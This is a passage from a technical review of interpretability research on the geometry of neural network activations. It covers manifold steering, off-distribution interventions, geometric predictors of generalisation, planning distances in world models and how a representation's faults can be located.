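This is better evidence than the forward test, because nobody forced the path through the activation centroids. It is also better than the equivalent test on the mountain car, where the "behaviour" was calculated from the activations themselves. But two choices made agreement easier. The search could change only the 32 PCA components in which natural activations vary most. The R² measures only the directions in which the activation curve extends, so departures in other directions don't lower it.

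Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* calls the match between activations and outputs striking because the two need not align. But the researchers intervened at layer 28, with only about three layers remaining, so that the model would have finished computing the answer. This choice also leaves little room for the geometry of the activations to differ from the geometry of the outputs. The results support the conclusion that the last layers read the answer from the arrangement of the activations, but they do not establish that the model uses a ring to work out which day comes four days after Monday. Wurgaft and colleagues list manipulating such intermediate quantities as future work.

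### Shapes learned from the prompt

The weekday ring could come from the training text, but a model can also form a new shape while reading a prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the points of a 5 by 5 grid. They gave Llama a list of 2,048 words produced by moving at random from each point to a neighbouring one. To predict the next word, the model has to work out which words are neighbours. They repeated this on a 9 by 9 cylinder, where the model placed more than 80 per cent of its probability on valid neighbours.

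Since position now has two coordinates, they fitted a surface to the activations instead of a curve. Distances along this surface correlated at 0.99 with distances along the output surface, for both the grid and the cylinder. For straight-line distances, the correlations were 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder.

Moving the activation along one coordinate of the surface moved the model's outputs up or down a column of the grid, and moving it along the other moved them along a row. Moving it in a straight line again made the outputs jump. The evidence that the two coordinates can be controlled separately is a set of plotted routes averaged over five prompts, with no score for how much one coordinate changed when the other was steered. The experiment still adds to the weekday results, because the nouns have no such arrangement in ordinary text and the model has to predict a position's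 neighbours rather than name the position.

A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a second coordinate for weekdays too. Grouping questions by the number of days to add (1–5, 6–10, 11–15 and 16–20) gave a separate circle for each group, and the circles stacked into a curved tube. Moving around any of the first three circles kept the days in order, but the model was less certain on the circles for larger numbers. Position along the tube therefore seems to reflect how unsure the model is.

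### Steering one belief without disturbing another

A good test of a shape is whether moving along it changes one factor and leaves a related one alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, another study from Goodfire, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.2 1B, which has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. They gave it lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and looked at the probabilities it assigned to the next number. After about 100 numbers, these probabilities closely matched the distribution the list came from, so the model had inferred the distribution's mean and standard deviation.

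As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with a standard deviation of 100, the activations traced a smooth, bent curve. They traced another as the standard deviation varied with the mean fixed at 500.

They then took activations from lists with a mean of 300 and tried to move the model's belief to a mean of 500. Adding half the difference between the centroids for 700 and 300 moved the mean but also made the distribution much wider. Following a spline through the intermediate centroids moved the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100.

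The bend is not something that theory would predict. Sarfati and colleagues describe steering the last layer's activations, and after that layer the model only rescales the activation, multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for each token, and converts the scores into probabilities. For a perfect bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score for the number x is

−(x − μ)² / 2σ² = −x²/2σ² + μx/σ² − μ²/2σ²

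The last term is the same for every x, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The rest changes linearly with μ. If the model's scores followed this formula and there were no rescaling, the halfway point would have a mean of exactly 500 and a standard deviation of exactly 100. The widening must therefore come from the rescaling or from scores that depart from the formula, which they are likely to do in the tails. After a list centred on 300, the formula makes 700 about 3,000 times less likely than 300, but a model that allows for unexpected values would give 700 a higher probability. Averaging two sets of scores with these heavier tails produces a wider distribution.

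The model also produces a wider distribution when it is uncertain. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of a list from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's mean adjusted quickly, but its distribution widened and took about 300 numbers to narrow again. The straight path may therefore move the model into a state that resembles its ordinary uncertainty, rather than one it has never been in.

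They also tried steering with probes from a classifier trained to tell the means apart, which gave one probe direction for each mean. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last, but a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means was less useful for means farther away. Adding one fixed probe direction widened the distribution, as adding the difference between centroids had. Gradually changing the direction by blending probes for neighbouring means kept the width steady, but only between about 300 and 500.

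An independent researcher repeated the study in May 2026 and found the same bent curves and contrast between the straight path and the spline. Blended probes also kept the width fairly steady, although the researcher had to choose the step size because the paper does not fully specify the method. Sarfati and colleagues report that the probe for an intermediate mean can be accurately estimated from its neighbours, but the match was much weaker in the repeat, even with the original code. A reported drop in the number of dimensions at the last layer also disappeared when the researcher trained the probes with a different algorithm. The steering result is therefore better supported than the details of the probes.

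The curves for the mean and the standard deviation also do not simply add. Neither Sarfati and colleagues nor the independent researcher could reconstruct activations for other combinations of the two values by adding a step along one curve to a step along the other. A route that changes the mean correctly at a standard deviation of 100 may therefore be wrong at 50.

### Activations the network never produces

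Each of these experiments inserts an activation that the network did not compute for that input. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if such an activation lies outside the range that the network normally produces. The network's response may then come from mechanisms it does not ordinarily use.

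They begin with patching, which replaces part of an activation in one run with the corresponding part from another run. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that, with enough patches, patching produces points outside every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

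They also found that three methods researchers use on real models displace activations: adding the difference between two averages, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace between runs. In each case, edited activations differed from natural ones more than two samples of natural activations differed from each other.

Displacement is not always harmful. Later layers may ignore the direction of the change, or respond only to whether a number is positive or negative. To show how it can mislead, Grant and colleagues built a small example with activations (a, b, c, d) and three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

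- Unit 1: 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- Unit 2: b − 0.5
- Unit 3: a + b − c − d

The network answers "A" if the units' total is above zero. The natural A activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), give totals of 0.25 and 0.5. The natural B activations, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), both give 0. Unit 3 outputs zero for all four activations.

The difference between the A and B averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which scores 0.5, so the network now answers "A". But the whole score comes from unit 3, which is never active for a natural A, so the answer doesn't show that the difference is the direction that represents A.

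The edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a context value that favours a third answer, C. When this value is 0.9, the edited network answers "C", although none of the natural activations would lead it to do so. An intervention that looks successful on a set of test prompts could therefore fail on others.

These arguments apply to manifold steering too. Staying on the curve keeps the first 64 components close to natural values, but the remaining 4,032 dimensions come from the original prompt. If that prompt's answer was Friday and the steering target is Monday, the edited activation combines Monday's components with Friday's remainder, much like the patch on the disc. Natural-looking outputs do not rule out a problem, since the small network also gave the expected answer. A more complete test would compare later-layer activity during steering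 with later-layer activity on ordinary questions with the same answer.

Grant and colleagues' remedy applies to methods that learn which subspace to swap. They average natural activations that have the values the edited activation is supposed to have, and add a training penalty for distance from that average. In a Llama-based model, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. In an artificial task, the penalty reduced the displacement from 0.032 to 0.007 on their measure, and the learned subspace worked better on classes left out of training.

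However, the average is not always a safe target. In the three-unit example, the average of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores zero, so the network does not classify it as A. Moving an edited activation towards the average helps only if the network behaves normally there. Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot reliably tell harmful displacement from harmless, and that their penalty reduces both.

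### Whether a fitted curve is a manifold

Another objection is to the word "manifold". *Single Token Geometry 04*, an essay responding to Wurgaft and colleagues, argues that they fitted curves to recorded activations and outputs without defining the object that produces them or giving a mathematical reason why the two curves should match. The essay presents its author's theory as the missing explanation, but no experiment that would test it against simpler ones.

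There are partial explanations for the match between activations and outputs. Karkada and colleagues derived the ring of months, but their derivation does not extend to a language model's outputs. The steering experiments used a late layer, and the few layers after it have to turn its activations into the outputs, which is an ordinary reason for the two to match.

The objection is stronger for the gaps between data points. Infinitely many smooth curves pass through seven centroids, and the researchers chose the type of curve and whether to close it. Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a low-dimensional approximation is useful for steering. They explicitly do not claim that a true smooth manifold exists, because their data are a limited number of facts in tight clusters.

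To test whether the curve is more than a convenient way to join the points, researchers can check whether natural activations also occur between them. This is hard for weekdays, because no day lies between Monday and Tuesday. It is easier for Sarfati and colleagues' number lists, because researchers can generate lists with a mean of 325 or 337 and see whether their activations fall on a curve fitted only to multiples of 50.

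## How well geometry predicts success and failure

Steering can show that a network's output depends on a shape, but only for inputs that researchers already have. For a diagnosis, we would like to use activations on familiar inputs to forecast how the network will do on untested ones. Researchers have found geometric measures that forecast this better than accuracy does, but they have also found networks whose geometry is a poor predictor of their behavior.

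### Crowded classes and poor transfer

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, borrow their approach from medicine, where doctors linked cholesterol to heart disease before anyone had worked out how the body processes fats. They look for a number that researchers can compute from a trained network and use to predict later failure, even if nobody knows the mechanism.

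Chou and colleagues studied image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. At the layer just before the classification, the activations for pictures of cats form a cloud of points, and those for dogs form another. They call each cloud an object manifold, although it contains all the variation within a class rather than a curve traced by one factor. The last step of the network is linear, so it can classify correctly only if flat boundaries separate the clouds.

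To measure how easily the clouds separate, suppose we project the activations onto N randomly chosen dimensions. The critical number of neurons, N_crit, is the smallest N for which a flat boundary still separates the clouds at least half the time. A lower number means better separated classes. Chou and colleagues express it as

N_crit = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

where P is the number of classes, D the effective dimension, R the effective radius and Ψ the effective utility. All three are averages over anchor points, which are the parts of each cloud that matter most for drawing the boundary. To find them for two classes, we take a random direction and pick one point from each cloud, so that the plane through the two points and the origin captures as much of the direction as possible. We then repeat this for many random directions. D is roughly the number of dimensions over which the anchor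 points spread, and R is how far they spread relative to the distance of the cloud's centre.

A small calculation helps explain utility, Ψ. If D is 10, R is 1 and Ψ is 1, two classes have an N_crit of 2 × 10 / 2 = 10. If both clouds shrink until R is 0.1 and Ψ stays at 1, the formula gives 20/101, or about 0.2. But N_crit for two classes cannot fall below 2, because even two single points define a plane, and a plane captures two dimensions of any random direction on average. So Ψ must drop to about 0.1 or less. Utility is low when a network has squeezed its classes far more than it needed to tell them apart.

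Chou and colleagues trained five types of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with many combinations of training settings. All the networks exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on the training pictures and scored between 88 and 95 per cent on new pictures of the same classes. The researchers then froze each network and fitted a new linear classifier to its activations for classes it had never seen, from CIFAR-100 or the larger collection ImageNet. Networks that were almost equally accurate on the familiar classes differed greatly on the new ones. Accuracy on the familiar classes predicted these differences only weakly, while lower effective dimension and utility strongly predicted worse performance on the new classes in all the settings they tried.

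Under the formula, a lower D makes classes easier to separate, but only the familiar ones. Chou and colleagues suggest that a network with low D and Ψ relies on a few specialised features, as when a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them. They did not identify the features, so this remains a hypothesis.

Untrained networks have a very high effective dimension and generalise badly, so high values are a good sign only among trained networks of similar accuracy. When the new pictures were noisy or blurred versions of the familiar classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

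### Twenty ImageNet models

For a more realistic test, Chou and colleagues used 20 network designs from PyTorch, a software library that offers two sets of trained weights for each. The newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. They measured D and Ψ on ImageNet pictures and predicted that the set with higher values would do better on nine other image collections, including ones of flowers, cars and skin conditions.

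MobileNet's older weights, for example, had an effective dimension of 13.07 and a utility of 0.956, compared with 10.06 and 0.924 for the newer ones. The older weights were 1.2 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet but did better on seven of the nine other datasets, including aircraft (41.6 against 34.9 per cent).

Across all designs for which the two measures yielded a prediction, 92 of 126 predictions (73 per cent) were right. Chou and colleagues report that choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37 per cent of the time. Their text mentions 15 such designs, but their table lists 14, which matches 126 predictions over nine collections.

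The result is less impressive than it first appears, because the measures favoured the older weights in 13 of the 14 cases. By the figures in the table, always choosing the older weights, without measuring anything, would have been right 85 times out of 126. The geometry did better than this rule only because it correctly favoured the newer weights for one design, WideResNet. The nine results for each design are also not independent, so the test is closer to 14 observations than to 126. For the two largest vision transformers, only one and four of the nine predictions were correct.

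The experiment establishes that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to transfer. It is weaker evidence that D and Ψ can pick the better of two models when neither set of weights tends to do better.

### A measure that changes sign

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, uses a simpler measure under the same name. Here the effective dimension is computed from all the activations pooled together, without class labels:

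(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. If the variance is equal in three directions and zero elsewhere, the result is 3. If it is 9 in one direction and 1 in another, the result is 100/82, or 1.2.

Across 52 ImageNet classifiers, the correlation between the effective dimension of the last layer and accuracy was 0.50, rising to 0.67 after Yadav controlled for the number of weights in each network. But among eight text models trained to label film reviews as positive or negative, the correlation was −0.96, so more accurate models tended to have smaller effective dimensions. The correlation was −0.94 among four models on a three-way task about whether one sentence follows from another.

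Yadav thinks what matters is how much a network changes the dimension of its input, in either direction. The number of classes might be a simpler explanation. If activations gather at K equally spaced points, one per class, they spread evenly over K − 1 dimensions. The ideal effective dimension is then 1 for two classes and 2 for three. The best text models were at 1.27 and 1.89 respectively, and the worst were at 4.43 and 5.21. For ten classes the ideal is 9. Yadav's CIFAR-10 networks were all below it, between 1.9 and 4.2, and a larger dimension went with higher accuracy. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so networks can be even further below the ideal. Yadav did not test this explanation, but it would mean that the effective dimension is informative only when we know the ideal value for the task.

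Two of Yadav's other results are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. One is a correlation of 0.69, across 15 language models, between the last layer's effective dimension and the ratio of that dimension to the first layer's. Some correlation is expected because the last layer's value appears in both quantities, and neither quantity measures accuracy.

Yadav also claims to have shown that geometry causally affects accuracy, by adding random noise to activations. The noise raised the effective dimension and lowered accuracy. But noise would lower a classifier's accuracy regardless of its effect on dimension, and the size of the drop varied widely. In one network the dimension rose by 219 and accuracy fell by 1.5 points, while in another the dimension rose by 666 and accuracy fell by 75.7 points.

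### When a planner relies on distance

Geometry should matter more when part of the system computes distances between activations. This happens in planning with a world model, a network like the mountain car network that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. A common planner tries many sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted final activation is closest, in straight-line distance, to the activation for a picture of the goal.

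Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, built world models on different frozen image encoders, including DINOv2 and MAE, which was trained to fill in missing parts of images. The MAE version had a loss about 100 times lower than the DINOv2 version, but it usually planned worse.

| Task | DINOv2 (small) | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through a maze (success rate) | 1.00 | 0.88 |
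| Pushing a T-shaped block (success rate) | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Passing through a gap in a wall (success rate) | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Arranging a rope (error) | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Arranging loose grains (error) | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Li and colleagues split the planner's error into two parts. Rollout error is the difference between the predicted final activation and the one the real environment would have produced. Distortion is how poorly distances between activations match the distances that matter for the task. A model with a small rollout error can still plan badly if its distances are distorted.

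They did not measure distortion, and call it only a "plausible contributor" to the gap. The losses may not be comparable, because each is measured in its own encoder's activation space. Dividing every activation by ten would reduce the squared error by a factor of 100 without changing the ranking of plans. The MAE model's lower loss is therefore weak evidence that it predicts better.

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, measured the distortion in one environment, where an agent has to move between two rooms joined by a door. Distances between activations rose with real distances up to about 80 units, levelled off, and fell slightly beyond about 120. A plan that took the agent farther from a distant goal could therefore get a better score. Yet a linear probe recovered the agent's position from the same activations with an R² of 0.99. Across four versions of the model, planning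 for goals 100 steps away succeeded more often in those whose activation distances agreed better with real distances.

| Version | Rank correlation between activation distance and real distance | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Run 2 | 0.872 | 80% |
| Run 0 | 0.846 | 66% |
| Phase 2 | 0.445 | 26% |
| Original developers' weights | 0.423 | 14% |

Singh also claims that success fell as one-step predictions became more accurate. The paper's table doesn't fully support this, because the version with the most accurate predictions (phase 2) was more successful than the original weights.

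To test the cause, Singh left the phase 2 network unchanged and replaced only the planner's measure of distance. When the planner compared positions decoded by the probe, success rose from 26 to 88 per cent. When it used a small network trained to estimate how many steps separate two video frames, success reached 98 per cent. This learned measure was worse at predicting straight-line distance, but its estimates were 24 per cent higher when the path crossed the wall between the rooms. With the original developers' weights, the order was reversed, and success was 70 per cent for decoded position and 34 per cent for the learned measure.

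So the right geometry for this planner is travel time, not the floor plan. But the experiment used one environment and one training run for each version. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) reports a similar gain in the same two rooms, where a learned measure raised a standard planner's success on distant goals from 13.3 to 73.0 per cent. With a second type of world model, though, the measure made no real difference (52.0 against 49.3 per cent).

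Other groups have reached compatible results. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) report that planning improved after they trained distances between activations to follow distances in the task. *VIScore* (2026) reports that a single score covering the encoder, predictor and planner explains success better than probes or path straightness. Geometry seems to predict planning failures well, provided the measurement matches how the planner uses the activations.

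### The same behaviour with different distances

Most networks contain no planner. An ordinary layer multiplies the previous layer's activation by a weight matrix, which still lets the geometry vary a surprising amount.

Let h be an activation and W the weights of the next layer, which computes Wh. Choose any matrix A that has an inverse, meaning that another matrix A⁻¹ undoes it. Replace every activation h with h′ = Ah, and replace the weights with W′ = WA⁻¹. The next layer now computes

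W′h′ = WA⁻¹Ah = Wh

so its result is the same for every input, and so is everything the network does afterwards. But the squared distance between two activations changes from (h₁ − h₂)ᵀ(h₁ − h₂) to

(h₁ − h₂)ᵀ AᵀA (h₁ − h₂)

These are equal for all pairs only if AᵀA is the identity matrix, which means that A is a rotation or a reflection.

For example, suppose four seasons lie on a ring, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). Neighbouring seasons are 1.41 apart and opposite seasons are 2 apart. Now suppose A divides the second coordinate by ten and the next layer multiplies it by ten, so the network behaves exactly as before. After A, the ring is a thin ellipse, with summer at (0, 0.1) and winter at (0, −0.1). Summer is now only 0.2 from winter but about 1.0 from spring, so its nearest neighbour is winter.

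Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied such changes to trained networks that classify small images. The networks' predictions did not change, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations shifted by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in another. About 16 per cent of each activation's ten nearest neighbours also changed. Cain reports about 28 per cent, based on an overlap score of 0.72, but that score divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined, so it corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours out of ten.

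Sommer and Schilling prove a related result for planning. Suppose an exact world model places one goal at (1, 0) and another at (0, 2), measured from the current state, so the first goal is closer. Stretching the first coordinate by a factor of three makes the second goal closer, but if the rest of the model is adjusted to match, it predicts just as well as before. A model's predictive accuracy therefore cannot determine whether its distances are suitable for planning.

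Some geometric properties survive any such change, and others survive only rotations and reflections.

| Property | Rotation or reflection | Any invertible matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Distances, angles and nearest neighbours | Kept | Can change |
| Effective dimension and shares of variance | Kept | Can change |
| Right angles between two factors' subspaces | Kept | Can change |
| What an unrestricted linear probe can recover | Kept | Kept |
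| Number of dimensions that a factor spans | Kept | Kept |
| Whether a path is straight, and where its midpoint lies | Kept | Kept |
| Whether a curve closes into a loop, and the order along it | Kept | Kept |

The steering results hold up well under this test, because if the midpoint between two activations lies off the curve of natural activations, it still does after the transformation. The residual from a Procrustes alignment, however, can change, as with the robot policy's stretched representation of the space around it.

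Even the properties in the lower half of the table are not completely reliable. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes adding neurons that respond to the input in arbitrary ways but whose outgoing weights are all zero. These neurons don't change the network's behaviour, but they add dimensions to the layer, and a probe might recover factors from it that the network never uses.

### How much the argument proves

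Taken at face value, the argument means that forecasts like those of Chou and colleagues should be impossible. Multiplying a network's last activations by a matrix that equalises the variance in all directions would raise Yadav's effective dimension to its maximum without changing any answer, or what a new linear classifier could learn in principle. So a high effective dimension can't cause a network to transfer well.

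*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that the scale of different directions in a representation is informative, so similarity measures should not ignore it. One reason is that when a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, a measure that is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation gives every arrangement of those inputs the same score. For example, if a network represents the twelve months as linearly independent vectors, such a transformation can place them in a ring in any order, so the measure could not detect a misplaced month.

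The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports a second reason from the same debate, which is that these transformations affect training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights by different amounts if we stretch the activations, so ordinary training probably produces only some of the geometries that would give the same behaviour. Effective dimension could then be a useful sign of how training went.

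The network's design also rules out many matrices. Where each neuron outputs zero for negative sums, only reordering neurons or rescaling each one by a positive factor keeps the behaviour the same, because a general matrix would mix neurons in a way the design can't reproduce. Most transformers divide each activation by a measure of its size before a layer reads it, so stretching one direction would affect all the others. Mild rescaling may matter little. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) rescaled the units of a small network by factors between 0.5 and 2, and a measure of how much its representation had wandered during training changed by 2.4 per cent on average.

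The argument therefore limits what a single measurement can establish. Distances that look wrong in one layer are a reason to check how the next layer uses them. A correlation between distances and failures across many normally trained networks can still be real, but it might not hold for a network trained by a very different method.

### A test where geometry added almost nothing

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested whether geometry could help explain the errors of V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta that predicts the activations for later parts of a video from earlier parts. Researchers sometimes treat a large prediction error as surprise and expect physically impossible events to produce larger errors.

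Hristov and colleagues rendered a ball falling toward either a solid platform or a hole. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the level of the platform or kept falling, so one of the two outcomes was impossible. The model's error was higher for stopping in both settings, even with the platform in place, where falling through was the impossible event.

They then tried to predict the difference in error between the impossible and the possible event in 256 scenes, using linear regressions fitted on 24 others. The basic regression used the type of scene and simple visual statistics, such as the amount of motion, and the expanded one also used distances between the model's activations. Adding the distances raised R² from 0.771 to 0.774, but the uncertainty range for the improvement included losses as well as gains. Geometry also brought no clear improvement when they repeated this with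 activations from five places in the model, or in a second task, predicting how much a change of colour would alter the error.

This negative result is narrow. The basic regression already included whether there was a platform, which determines the direction of the effect, so the distances could only help predict the remaining variation. Hristov and colleagues also devised the analysis after seeing other results, and they tried only linear models. They measured how far activations moved, but did not compare the shape the activations formed with an ideal one. Changing the colours moved an activation by about 57 per cent of the typical distance between unrelated videos in the first layer and by 8 per cent in the last, but this orderly pattern was almost no use for predicting when the model's errors would be large.

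### Two ways to add on a ring

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for networks that give the same answers by different means. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Each network placed the numbers on several rings, with the number a at the angle θₐ = 2πka/59, where k is a whole number that differs from ring to ring.

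Nanda and colleagues had already worked out one method that such networks use, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. It adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

Zhong and colleagues found that some networks used another method, the pizza. It averages the two points, which gives

cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2) × (cos((θₐ + θ_b)/2), sin((θₐ + θ_b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum, so later layers can work out the answer from that line. This works poorly when a and b are nearly opposite on the ring, because the midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. For a = 0, b = 29 and k = 1, the midpoint is only 0.027 from the centre of a ring with radius 1. On a ring with k = 2, the same two numbers are nearly side by side, and the midpoint is 0.999 from the centre. By combining rings,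 a pizza network can get every sum right.

Networks with ordinary attention, where the weight given to each input depends on the inputs, tended to learn the clock algorithm, while networks with constant attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues conclude that even a simple task admits several algorithms, and that small changes in design can determine which one a network learns. Both algorithms start from a ring, so finding the ring does not show which one a network uses. The geometry one step later is more useful, because it shows on which sums a pizza network has the least margin for error.

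Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute the distinction in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They grouped all the neurons that work on the same ring and analysed the shape each group formed, in hundreds of trained networks. They found that the two designs produced equivalent shapes and argue that both implement the same algorithm. The disagreement is partly about how much two computations must differ to count as different algorithms. It also affects diagnosis, since a researcher who studied a few neurons might report two kinds of network but find only one after studying the whole group.

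### One picture from two kinds of network

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that each produce a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and outputting its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the others with ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures, including a skull and a butterfly.

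The networks' outputs were almost identical, but their intermediate neurons differed. In the Picbreeder networks, many neurons showed recognisable parts or symmetries of the picture, and changing one weight could produce a meaningful variation, such as opening the skull's mouth. In the networks trained by gradient descent, the intermediate patterns were irregular, and changing a weight usually deformed the picture in several ways at once. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because unrelated parts of the picture influence each other. They suggest that large models may have the same problem, which could harm their generalisation, creativity and ability to keep learning.

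In this comparison, we clearly cannot infer the networks' structure from their output, but there is little evidence that the structure predicts failure. Each network draws only one picture, so the researchers can check every possible input, and both networks pass. The networks behave differently only when somebody changes their weights, so structure may predict how well a network responds to editing or further training rather than how well it performs as it is. Extending the finding from these tiny networks to large models is conjecture, and the paper's subtitle calls it a "hypothesis".

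### Orbits without a force

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' later positions very accurately. They then trained it further on a few examples to output the force acting on a planet. If the model had represented its inputs in terms of Newton's mechanics, those examples should have been enough for it to extend the law to new cases. But the forces it predicted were badly wrong. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted these forces, they got nonsensical laws of gravity that differed between sets of solar systems.

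They interpret this as evidence that the model relied on rules of thumb for particular situations. In a similar test with Othello, the model tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Shai and colleagues had to rule out a similar problem in their work on belief states.

Force may not have been the right factor to look for. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network that fits an ellipse to past positions can continue an orbit without representing force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the training. When the model predicted positions as continuous numbers and received slightly noisy histories, it learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, which aren't enough to fit an ellipse well, representations of force appeared. These results support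 Vafa and colleagues' observation that accurate prediction does not guarantee the expected structure. They also suggest that the structure depends on what the task and the design make necessary, so a researcher has to consider those requirements before choosing an ideal geometry.

The missing force did predict the model's failure at a new task that depends on force, though not a failure in forecasting orbits. Similarly, Chou and colleagues' networks with overcompressed classes failed on new classes.

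### Separate coordinates that fail to combine

*Compositional Generalization Requires More Than Disentangled Representations* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks that represent two factors separately can handle new combinations of them. It gave the networks the most favourable conditions by supplying the factors separately, as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point where they had to draw a bright spot. The training examples left out every position in a square at the centre of the picture, but included each of the square's horizontal and vertical coordinates in other combinations.

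The network failed on new positions, often drawing several spots instead of one. Liang and colleagues found that its output for a new position was roughly a sum of training pictures, some with the same horizontal coordinate and some with the same vertical one. The network had stored pictures to overlay and had not learned to draw a spot at an arbitrary pair of coordinates. It failed whether they supplied each coordinate as a plain number or as a pattern over many neurons. Montero and colleagues (2021) and Xu and colleagues (2022) had earlier found that how well a network separates factors is a poor predictor of whether it can combine them in new ways.

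The network did fill in the square when its design or well-chosen training pictures forced it to keep the two coordinates separate all the way to the pixels. The failure is therefore weaker evidence against using geometry to predict success than it seems. Liang and colleagues measured how separate the coordinates were at each layer and found that, in the networks that failed, the separation broke down in later layers. A measurement at the input would have wrongly predicted success, but one taken deeper in the network would have predicted the failure.

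## Finding where a representation breaks

Liang and colleagues could identify where in their networks the failure arose, and a repair depends on knowing this. To repair a model that gives wrong answers about months, for example, we need to know which values of which factor it gets wrong, which layer's activations are the first to go wrong, and which step of the computation is responsible.

### From a wrong answer to a faulty step

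A researcher first runs the network on inputs that cover a factor's whole range and calculates the error rate for each value. The choice of factor can hide a fault. Suppose a language model answers questions such as "What month is four months after June?" When the answer is March, the numbers in the question may add up to 3, 15, or 27. Sorting the errors by sum would expose a model that always got 3 right and always got 27 wrong, whereas sorting by answer would make it look mediocre on every month. The range matters too, because ordinary tests can miss a fault completely, as they did with the paused robot arm.

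The researcher then compares each value's activations with the ideal geometry, looking at both the centroid and the spread around it. Suppose ten values should lie 36° apart on a circle, and the next layer picks the closest one. If a value's centroid is more than 18° out of place, the network will consistently give the neighbouring value for most inputs with that value. If the centroid is in the right place but the activations scatter around it, only some inputs will be assigned to a neighbouring value, about 7 per cent when the standard deviation is 10° and about 32 per cent when it is 18°.

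Repeating the comparison at each layer shows where the failing values first separate from the others. But a later layer can undo a distortion, so an odd shape may not cause the failure. To test whether it does, the researcher swaps activations between a run that fails and a run that works. The researcher can divide the computation into the inputs, the step that combines them into a result, and the readout that turns the result into an answer.

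| Swap | If the inputs are faulty | If the combining step is faulty | If the readout is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put correct inputs into the failing run | Right answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| Put a correct result into the failing run | Right answer | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| Put the failing run's result into a run with a working readout | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Right answer |

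If more than one part is faulty, no single swap will fix everything. Swaps can also mislead by creating activations that the network never produces on its own, as Grant and colleagues described.

### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "four months after June" by treating June as 6, adding 4 in ordinary base 10, and converting 10 to October. It does this even though it represents the months as a ring, where moving four places round from June would give the same answer.

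The model does the computation at the last token of the prompt. Attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, bring the offset (4) there at about layer 15 and the month by layer 18. The model represents each number on several Fourier planes. On a plane with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T.

| Period | June (6) | Offset (4) | Sum (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
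| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° |
| 10 | 216° | 144° | 0° |
| 20 | 108° | 72° | 180° |
| 50 | 43° | 29° | 72° |

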